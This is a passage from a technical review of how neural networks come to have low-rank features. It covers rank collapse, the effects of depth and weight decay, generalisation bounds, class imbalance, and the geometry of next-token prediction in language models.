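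Another 27 per cent of the regression runs had activations of rank one and stayed there. This happened in 44 per cent of the plain ReLU-type networks and 9 per cent of those with skip connections. These networks are not evidence for a low-rank bias in classifiers, because almost all of them failed to learn. In a repeat of the main grid with three random seeds, every rank-one network had already reached rank one after a single step. Their deep layers had lost the differences between inputs before training could use them. On CIFAR-10, 41 of 192 plain convolutional networks also collapsed to rank one, and all 41 classified at the level of chance.

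The successful CIFAR-10 runs show that the measured rank depends strongly on the choice of matrix. Six ResNets ended with effective ranks between 11.6 and 14.5, above the neural-collapse rank of 9. Images of the same class still had different activations, which added directions to the activation matrix that averaging over each class would remove. The class means could have had rank 9 or much less. One plain convolutional network had a stable rank below 1.2 and an effective rank above 10, yet it classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly. ReLU activations are never negative, so they usually share a large mean, and this one direction can keep the stable rank near 1 even when the classes differ along many weaker directions.

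Measurements of the weights are less direct evidence about feature rank because of the ReLUs between layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks the singular values of the weight matrices during training.

### What raises and lowers the rank

The direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

| Change | Effect on rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
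| More layers in a plain head | Lower | Garrod and colleagues: logits, no weight decay |
| Wider head | Usually higher | Garrod and colleagues: logits; Súkeník and colleagues: simulated features |
| Stronger weight decay | Lower | Súkeník and colleagues: class means; Garrod and Keating: simulated logits |
| Higher learning rate | Lower if only the head and its inputs carry a penalty, otherwise unclear | Súkeník and colleagues: class means |
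| Smaller initial logits | Lower with 100 or more classes | Masarczyk and colleagues: logits |
| Layer normalisation | Higher | Masarczyk and colleagues: last hidden layer |
| Skip connections | Fewer networks stuck at rank one | Gowda and Mittal: activations |
| Easier images | Lower | Súkeník and colleagues: class means; Garrod and colleagues: logits |

Several apparent conflicts come from differences in measurement. On CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues found no reduction, while Garrod and colleagues did. Masarczyk and colleagues counted singular values above a threshold, whereas Garrod and colleagues used an effective rank, which also falls when the weaker values shrink without vanishing. The networks also differed, because only Garrod and colleagues added a head. In the ReLU heads of Súkeník and colleagues, whether the rank falls below the neural-collapse rank also depends on whether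 it is measured before or after the last ReLU, and with many classes or layers the rank climbs gradually over the last few layers.

Another reason the effect of width on real networks is uncertain is that widening a head changes the ratio of its parameters to the body's. Súkeník and colleagues found the outcome hard to interpret because of this. Garrod and colleagues' results for heads 50 to 200 wide agree with the simulations but cover only ten classes.

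### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies varied the main factors independently while holding the quality of the fit constant. A better test would use one body, such as a ResNet, on at least 100 classes. With 100 classes, the simplex, opposite pairs and polygon have ranks of 99, 50 and 2. The test would train heads on this body at four depths from one to eight layers and three widths no smaller than the number of classes, with and without skip connections. It would also use three strengths of weight decay and three initial logit scales. The widths, decay strengths and logit scales would include the values engineers normally use. This makes 216 combinations, and because identical settings can give different ranks, each would need about five random seeds, for a total of 1,080 runs.

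Every run would have to reach the same training accuracy, without data augmentation, and then the same training loss, because two networks at 100 per cent accuracy can be at very different stages of training. At those points one would record the singular values of the logits and of the class means before and after every ReLU. Publishing the full spectra would let readers apply any threshold or definition of effective rank.

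If depth itself favours low rank, adding plain layers should lower the rank at every logit scale, even without weight decay, and skip connections in the head should largely remove the effect. If neural collapse is the normal outcome, ranks should stay near 99 at ordinary settings, and further training should raise the rank of the low-rank runs towards 99. If the starting point determines the rank, runs with the same head should end at different ranks depending on the seed and the initial logit scale, and further training should not make those ranks converge.

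## Does a lower rank make a better classifier?

Theorists also disagree about whether a low rank is good for a classifier. Huh and colleagues propose that it helps explain why deep networks generalise, or perform well on examples outside the training set. Garrod and colleagues expect solutions below the neural-collapse rank to generalise worse. Much of this disagreement comes from using "lower rank" for two different changes. Features can vary in many directions within a class, and a network can drop these directions without moving the classes closer together. Once only the K-1 directions between the class means are left, reducing the rank further narrows the angle between at least two classes.

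### The simplicity argument

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks 32 units wide and computed the effective rank of the similarity matrix for the features of 256 random inputs. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks before any training. They conjecture that as depth grows, a larger share of possible weights gives low-rank features, so training is more likely to end at such weights. The bias would then come from the architecture, not gradient descent. In linear networks, they also found the bias with several other optimisers, including random search.

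One argument linking low rank to generalisation is that images and other natural data vary in relatively few directions, and labels in fewer still. A network that memorises each training example separately needs more directions than one that has learned the common structure.

Their regression experiments test this argument directly because the rank of the correct answer is known. Networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers all fitted the training data, and the deeper ones ended with lower effective ranks, but those with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data. In a separate test, very deep networks could not fit the training data when the task had a high rank. A low-rank bias therefore helped when it brought the network's rank close to that of the task, but hurt when it pushed the network's rank below it.

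Huh and colleagues also improved accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet by replacing single weight matrices with products of several matrices, which doesn't change which functions the network can represent. This is the most practical evidence for the simplicity argument, but the extra matrices can also speed up training, so the gain may not come from the lower rank.

Other experiments suggest a small benefit at most. When Galanti and colleagues used smaller batches to lower the rank of ResNet-18's weight matrices, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved slightly, in settings where every network fitted the training images perfectly. However, batch size affects other things besides rank, and they conclude that low rank is probably not necessary for generalisation. The published version, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (2025), describes the effect on test performance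 as noticeable but marginal.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) comes closer to a causal test. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, lowers the rank of the features. Inducing low-rank features directly did not improve generalisation on natural data. In that setting, low rank looks like a side effect of the training method rather than the source of its benefits.

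### Bounds that reward low rank

A generalisation bound limits, with high probability, the gap between a network's training loss and its loss on new data. A low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters than entries, so a network with low-rank layers belongs to a smaller class of functions and can have a tighter bound.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove such a bound for two-layer ReLU networks with one output, trained by SGD with squared-error loss and weight decay. For a network of width m with n input numbers and N training examples, the usual bound grows like the square root of

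mn × log m × log N / N

and theirs replaces the product mn by the sum m+n. In their MNIST experiment the width is 32,768, the images have 784 pixels and there are 9,000 of them. With all constants set to 1, the usual bound is about 520 and the improved one about 19. Since the proof scales outputs and labels to lie between 0 and 1, the squared error can never exceed 1, and neither bound says anything about this network. The improved bound would fall below 1 only with more than five million images.

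The theorem also makes a very restrictive assumption, that the gradient, including weight decay, is zero on every possible batch at the end of training. Swapping one example in a batch for another must then leave the gradient at zero, so all examples must contribute the same matrix to it. In the first layer, each contribution is a column vector multiplied by the example's input, written as a row. Unless all the inputs are multiples of a single vector, the contributions can be equal only if they are all zero, and weight decay then forces the first layer to zero. For real images, the theorem therefore covers only a network that gives every image the same output.

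Chen and colleagues also prove a version for small gradients, where the first layer lies within 2Bε/μ of a rank-one matrix. Here B is the batch size, ε the largest batch gradient and μ the decay strength. The largest gradient they measured on MNIST was 92. With batches of 64 and a decay strength of 1, the bound is about 11,800, which is 23 times the norm of the random matrix they use for comparison.

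Their experiments show that strong weight decay lowers the stable rank, from about 600 to about 1 on MNIST, and narrows the gap between training and test error. On their other data set, of California house prices, the training error rose at the same time, and a narrower gap is of little use if the network fits the training data badly.

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, treat deep networks. Their bound is proportional to

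C^L × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × L × r × √(h/N)

where L is here the total number of layers, r the largest rank of any layer, h the largest width and C an unspecified constant. Earlier bounds based on Frobenius norms grow like r^(L/2), because each layer contributes its own factor of √r. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by showing that the layer of lowest rank limits how much the outputs of the whole chain can vary.

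For a network with ten layers of width 64 and rank 9, spectral norms of 1, inputs of length 1 and 50,000 training images, the older Frobenius bound gives about 835. The new bound gives 3.2 before it is multiplied by C^10, and another earlier bound, by Bartlett and colleagues, gives 3.4. The new bound is smaller than Bartlett's only if the rank is less than the number of layers, L, and the factor C^L is left out. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that this factor is an artefact of the proof.

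They also argue that neural collapse tightens the bound, since it reduces a layer's rank to K-1. The strongest version of their argument, in which the collapsed layers drop out of the bound altogether, relies on a layer of rank one, which neural collapse produces only with two classes. In this paper, low rank therefore means rank K-1 rather than the full width of the layer, and neural collapse is an example of it.

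### Margins below rank K-1

Neither bound shows whether a rank below K-1 is better still, because a lower-rank solution may need larger weights for the same margin. For a linear head with ten classes and balanced layers, we can compare arrangements by scaling each to a margin of 1 and multiplying its rank, spectral norms and feature length, which are the parts of Pinto and colleagues' bound that differ between arrangements. This product doesn't depend on the depth of the head.

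| Arrangement | Rank | Margin divided by norm of logit matrix | Rank-based bound, relative to simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 9 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Opposite pairs | 5 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Polygon | 2 | 0.03 | 2.7 |

Even by a measure that rewards low rank, the pairs are only slightly better than the simplex, and the polygon is much worse. The comparison is rough because it treats the features as fixed, even though training chooses them too.

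The third column supports Garrod and colleagues' expectation. For logits of a given size, the margin shrinks as the rank falls, and they describe the low-rank solutions as worse classifiers in this normalised sense. For weights of a given size, however, a deep head gives low-rank solutions the larger margin, which is why depth favours them. A theory that linked generalisation to the margin per unit of weight norm would therefore predict that low-rank solutions generalise better.

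Garrod and colleagues plotted test performance against effective rank for the 45 MNIST classifiers in their experiments on head depth and width. The line of best fit showed poorer generalisation at lower effective rank, but they warn that the relation is not absolute. A randomly initialised network can have a high effective rank and still generalise poorly. Neural collapse has a lower rank than such networks, yet it generalised best among the solutions they observed.

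The scatter cannot separate the effect of rank from that of the head, because adding layers lowers the rank but may also harm test performance in other ways. MNIST is also an easy data set, so differences in test accuracy tend to be small.

### Compressed networks on unfamiliar data

Masarczyk and colleagues tested their low-rank networks on data from outside the training distribution. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the features of each layer. On the original task, the networks trained from small initial logits reached nearly their final accuracy in earlier layers, and their final accuracy could be comparable to that of normally trained networks. An engineer could therefore remove some later layers with little loss of accuracy on that task.

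Probes for a different task gave the opposite result. The new task was SVHN, photographs of house numbers, for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-100 for the ImageNet-1k networks. In the table, "layers needed" is the share of the network that comes before a probe reaches 99 per cent of the last layer's accuracy on the original task. "Transfer loss" is the drop in accuracy on the new task from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best layer's accuracy. Each entry gives normal training first and small initial logits second.

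| Network | Training data | Layers needed | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 100%, 83% | 19%, 50% |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 100%, 68% | 16%, 51% |
| ResNet34 | ImageNet-100 | 100%, 85% | 6%, 52% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-100 | 100%, 78% | 5%, 50% |
| ResNet34 | ImageNet-1k | 100%, 82% | 5%, 23% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 100%, 78% | 5%, 22% |

The rank of the logits does not explain these losses well. In ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 10 left the rank unchanged but increased the transfer loss from 12 to 37 per cent. At a temperature of 200, which lowered the rank, the loss was 50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where temperature had no effect on the rank, the transfer loss of a ResNet18 rose from 8 to 52 per cent. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, small initial logits lowered the rank, yet the transfer loss fell slightly, from 58 to 53 per cent. The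 features probably lose variation that doesn't help tell the training classes apart but would help with house numbers, and this can happen while the logits keep their full rank.

The same compression makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. Masarczyk and colleagues used NECO, a detection method that relies on unfamiliar images tending to have features perpendicular to the class means. They scored it by the probability that it rates a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. For ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, small initial logits raised the score from 62 to 76 per cent. With the data sets exchanged, it rose from 74 to 86 per cent. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger data set gained far less, from 92 to 94 per cent and from 98.1 to 98.3 per cent.

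Across several networks, better accuracy on the new task went with worse detection. The two goals conflict because a probe needs features that describe unfamiliar images in detail, whereas NECO works best when those images have little in common with the training classes. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites detection methods that deliberately create low-rank features, but also a 2020 finding by Shah and colleagues that extreme simplicity bias can worsen performance outside the training distribution.

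### Variation within classes and separation between them

Most of the evidence for low rank is about removing variation that the task does not need. Huh and colleagues measure the rank of features for individual test examples, which includes the variation within each class. Galanti and colleagues average the rank over all of a network's weight matrices, most of which are far from the logits. The theorems on minimal rank and Garrod and colleagues' scatter instead concern the directions that separate the classes. On this reading, test performance should be best at a rank near K-1 and worse above or below it, which is the pattern Garrod and colleagues describe in their remark about random networks and neural collapse.

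With many classes, reducing the rank moderately below K-1 should lower accuracy only slightly, and large losses should appear only at much lower ranks. On CIFAR-100, Masarczyk and colleagues' compressed ResNets stayed above rank 50, where class vectors arranged in opposite pairs already have almost the same margin as a simplex. The right rank may also be below K-1 if the classes are related, for instance if several are kinds of dog.

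Second, removing variation within classes may help or make no difference on the original task, but the transfer losses suggest that it discards information useful for other tasks. Neural collapse removes all such variation from the last layer's features, so the simplex is not necessarily the best arrangement for a network that will be reused.

### Matching the training loss

None of these studies compared networks with the same architecture and training loss but different ranks. Rank changed together with the head in Garrod et al., the temperature in Masarczyk et al., and the batch size in Galanti et al. Earlier studies of neural collapse compared collapsed networks with less-trained ones, so Garrod et al. suggest using low-rank solutions as a control group.

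One way to do this with little compute would be to fix the last weight matrix and train only the body. With a hundred classes, the rows of that matrix could form a simplex, opposite pairs, a polygon or a softmax code of intermediate rank. Training would stop at the same loss in every case. A penalty on the spread of features within each class would vary the other kind of rank independently.

The comparison should use test accuracy as well as test loss, because a polygon needs much larger logits to reach the same training loss, and larger logits increase the test loss on each mistake. If the reading above is right, accuracy should stay nearly flat from rank 99 to rank 50 and fall as the rank approaches 2. Reducing the spread within classes should maintain or slightly improve accuracy on the original task, but lower the accuracy of probes on new tasks.

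## Unequal classes and language models

Nearly all the theorems so far assume classes of equal size and at least K-1 feature dimensions, the minimum needed for a simplex. Many real data sets have unequal classes. Language models also have too few dimensions for a simplex, and the same input can have several correct answers.

### The geometry for unequal classes

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, found the arrangement that replaces the simplex in a head with one weight matrix (L = 1). Their theorem covers data sets with two class sizes, with each large class R times the size of each small one. As with equal classes, the max-margin solution is the logit matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those with a margin of at least 1. Its columns are the same as under neural collapse, and the class sizes change only the number of copies of each column, so every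 gap still equals 1.

The proof generalises the earlier bound for L = 1, which summed all the gaps with equal weight. For any matrix B whose singular values are at most 1, the nuclear norm of Z is at least the inner product of Z with B. If each column of B sums to zero and is positive only at the correct class, this inner product is a weighted sum of gaps, and a margin of 1 makes it at least the sum of the weights. The best B is the solution with every nonzero singular value replaced by 1. The hard step is to show that each column of this matrix is positive only at the correct class.

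The unequal numbers of copies make the singular values of Z unequal, which changes the weights and features that produce the logits. The table applies the formulas of Thrampoulidis and colleagues to four classes, two large and two small. The last column uses the entropy-based effective rank.

| Size ratio R | Angle between weight vectors of large classes | Angle between weight vectors of small classes | Effective rank of Z |
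|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.5° | 109.5° | 3.0 |
| 10 | 117° | 85° | 2.7 |
| 100 | 118° | 56° | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 119° | 19° | 2.0 |

The true rank is 3 in every row. An experimenter who computes the effective rank from the logits of all training examples could therefore mistake class imbalance for a low-rank bias. If the logits are first averaged into one column per class, the logit matrix is exactly S and its effective rank stays at 3.

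When R is 10, the large classes also have weight vectors 1.4 times as long as those of the small classes, but feature vectors only two thirds as long. The penalty includes a class's weight vector once but its feature vector once per example, so for a large class, longer weights and shorter features give a smaller penalty.

With more than two classes of unequal size, weight decay affects the shape of the solution as well as its scale. At a minimum of the regularized loss, the cross-entropy gradient has to balance the nuclear-norm penalty, which acts with equal strength on every nonzero singular value. At any multiple of the max-margin solution, the gradient is proportional to the solution, so it is larger in directions with larger singular values. The two can balance only if all the singular values are equal, which requires equal classes or K = 2. Thrampoulidis and colleagues conclude that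 no positive amount of decay gives exactly the max-margin solution for unequal classes, though the trained solution approaches it as the decay goes to zero. The directions that separate the small classes have the weakest gradient, so decay should shrink them most.

In the extreme case, the weight vectors of the small classes coincide, an effect Fang and colleagues named minority collapse. This lowers the rank, but the network no longer labels the small classes correctly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that minority collapse does not happen when weight decay and class imbalance are both moderate.

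They also trained a ResNet-18 on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks approached the new geometry much faster than they approached the simplex. The fit was consistently better for the weights than for the features. It got worse as the imbalance grew, so the theorem describes mildly unbalanced data best.

### Unequal classes in deep heads

The replacement geometry has rank K-1, so a deep plain head should disfavour it for the same reason it disfavours the simplex. Garrod and Keating prove this for two class sizes and at least four classes, provided the weight decay is weak enough and the head has enough layers. They take the best one-layer arrangement at the given decay strength as the counterpart of neural collapse. The decay must be weak because their argument relies on a difference in rank, and stronger decay could lower the rank of that arrangement through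 minority collapse.

Their theorem doesn't specify how many layers are needed, but a direct comparison suggests that a few are enough. With four classes of 50, 50, 5 and 5 examples, L = 3 and every arrangement scaled to a margin of 1, the sum of σ^p that determines the weight penalty is 6.44 for the replacement geometry. For opposite pairs, the sum is 5.88 if the two large classes form one pair and the two small classes the other, but 6.48 if each large class is paired with a small one. Opposite pairs therefore reduce the sum only when classes are matched by size. The best pairing reduces it by 6 per cent with equal classes, 9 per cent here and 14 per cent when R is 100, so in this example the advantage of low rank grows with imbalance.

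### A vocabulary larger than the width

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary (words and pieces of words) and whose input is the text so far (the context). The last weight matrix multiplies a feature vector of d numbers, so the logits have rank at most d, however the model is trained. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. A simplex with one vertex per token would need nearly as many dimensions as there are tokens.

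For equally frequent tokens, theory instead predicts a softmax code on the sphere in d dimensions. The logarithmic bounds of Jiang and colleagues imply that its margin need not be much smaller than the simplex's.

Wu and Papyan looked for this arrangement in 230 transformers trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had widths of 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers, and trained for at most ten epochs. With larger models and longer training, the features for each next token clustered more tightly, and the class means spread more evenly over the sphere. The weight vectors did not align better with the class means, but their alignment became more uniform across tokens.

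Part of the trend with width would appear without any training, because the typical cosine between random vectors falls from about 0.125 at width 64 to 0.031 at width 1,024. Comparing random seeds is more informative because it holds the architecture fixed. Wu and Papyan found that seeds with more collapse also did better on held-out text, but this concerns the quality of the model, and none of their collapse measures is the rank.

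### Several valid continuations

More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. No model can predict the token after this phrase with certainty, so the cross-entropy cannot approach zero. The theorem on neural collapse in transformers does not cover this case.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the training data by distinct context and records how often each token follows it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies. If two tokens both occur after a context, the gap between their logits must then equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies (their log-odds), which is finite. A token that never occurs there needs a probability of zero, which softmax approaches only as the gap between its logit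 and those of the tokens that do occur grows without limit.

In the model that Thrampoulidis analyses, the context vectors are fixed and only the last weight matrix trains. Under gradient descent, the weights then behave differently in two perpendicular subspaces. In one, they converge to a finite matrix that reproduces the log-odds. In the other, they grow without bound in the direction of the smallest-norm matrix that gives all the observed tokens of a context equal logits, at least 1 above the logit of every other token. The growing part depends only on which tokens follow each context, and their frequencies affect only the finite part. If a single token follows each context, the finite part is zero and the result reduces to the max-margin theorem for ordinary classes.

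The theorem assumes that some weight matrix can meet both requirements. Such a matrix is guaranteed to exist if the context vectors are linearly independent, but they can't be for real text, which has far more distinct contexts than any model has dimensions.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) train the context vectors too in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who compared optimisers.) Their model is the unconstrained features model with L = 1, with tokens as classes and contexts as examples. They follow its solution as weight decay goes to zero, and the growing part of the logits now minimises the nuclear norm.

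A small example shows the result. Suppose "sat" follows "the dog" three times in four and "ran" once in four, both follow "the cat" equally often, and "red" and "blue" follow "the car is" equally often. When the growing part has been scaled up by 10, the logits are approximately:

| Context | sat | ran | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 5.55 | 4.45 | -5 | -5 |
| the cat | 5 | 5 | -5 | -5 |
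| the car is | -5 | -5 | 5 | 5 |

The gap of 1.10 between "sat" and "ran" after "the dog" is log 3, and it stays at that value as training continues, while the entries near 5 keep growing. The growing part can be found from a table that has 1 for each token that occurs after a context and 0 for the rest, with each context's average subtracted. Zhao and colleagues give a test for whether this centred table is the exact solution. The test replaces the table's nonzero singular values by 1 and checks that every entry for a token that does not occur after the context is negative, which holds in this example.

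The growing part has rank 1, although neural collapse would need rank 3 if the four tokens were separate classes. The log-odds of "the dog" add a second direction, with a singular value of 0.63 compared with 17.3 for the first. The low rank comes from the data, in which the only lasting distinction is between contexts followed by verbs and contexts followed by colours. Depth can't be the cause, because the head has a single weight matrix. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every possible set of k tokens followed some context, the token vectors would form a simplex, whatever k is.

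The direction of each context vector also comes to depend only on the context's set of continuations. "The dog" and "the cat" become parallel despite their different frequencies, and "the car is" points the opposite way. A context followed sometimes by "sat" and sometimes by "blue" would be perpendicular to all three. The vectors for "sat" and "ran" also become parallel, as do the average features of the contexts before each. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the loss is minimised when contexts with the same set of continuations collapse together, rather than by the collapse by next token that Wu and Papyan measured.

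*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that the main directions of the centred table correspond to latent linguistic concepts, much as the single direction in the example separates verbs from colours.

Experiments support the predicted geometry in very small settings. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 128 on text with 104 different tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The angles between its context vectors closely matched the prediction. When they trained on contexts of varying length, the match was only coarse, and contexts that ended in the same token had similar vectors even if their continuations differed.

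### Crowding is not a preference for low rank

A network stores features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, which causes some interference between them. Wu and Papyan note that this term fits any language model with many more tokens than dimensions. If the token vectors in such a model are evenly spread, the angles between them are nearly equal, so they resemble a simplex.

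The likeness says little about training. For K vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between two of them is at least

(K - d) / (d(K - 1))

which is close to 1/d when K is much larger than d. Random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so they nearly reach the minimum already. For the 29,233 tokens of TinyStories and a width of 1,024, the typical cosine is about 0.031 in both cases. Under neural collapse it would be -0.00003.

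A set of vectors reaches this minimum exactly when all d of its singular values are equal, so its effective rank is d. Crowded but well-spread vectors therefore use every dimension equally, whereas a bias towards low rank would leave some dimensions nearly unused. The two effects are separate in the problem that Zhao and colleagues analyse. The width appears as a hard limit on the rank of Z, and the weight penalty appears as a nuclear norm, which would be there at any width.

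The two effects also imply different gains from widening a model. Doubling the width roughly halves the smallest possible average squared cosine between token vectors. Small random errors in the logits raise the cross-entropy in proportion to their square, so if overlap between these vectors causes much of a language model's loss, doubling the width should halve that part. A model with a strong learned bias toward low rank would gain much less, because it would leave the added dimensions unused.

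### Open questions for large models

These results are far from showing which effect sets the rank in a large language model. Wu and Papyan's largest model had 205 million parameters. The theory of Zhao and colleagues requires the width to be at least the vocabulary size and the loss to be near its minimum, and they acknowledge that the best current models are not trained that far. They also use vanishing weight decay in place of gradient descent without proving that the two agree.

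The paper's one test with a width below the vocabulary size is weaker than it looks. The transformer stayed 64 wide, and an added linear layer produced either 64 or 128 features for the 104 tokens. A linear layer cannot raise the rank of its input, so the logits had rank at most about 64 in both cases, which may be why the two runs reached similar geometries.

A more direct test would be to train models of several widths on the same text and compare the singular values of their context vectors. If the effective rank keeps rising in proportion to the width, the width is limiting it. If the rank levels off, a learned preference for low rank is one explanation, but unequal token frequencies and shared continuations would also lower it. To separate these explanations, one could compute the spectrum predicted from the continuation table and check whether the trained model's spectrum falls below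 it.
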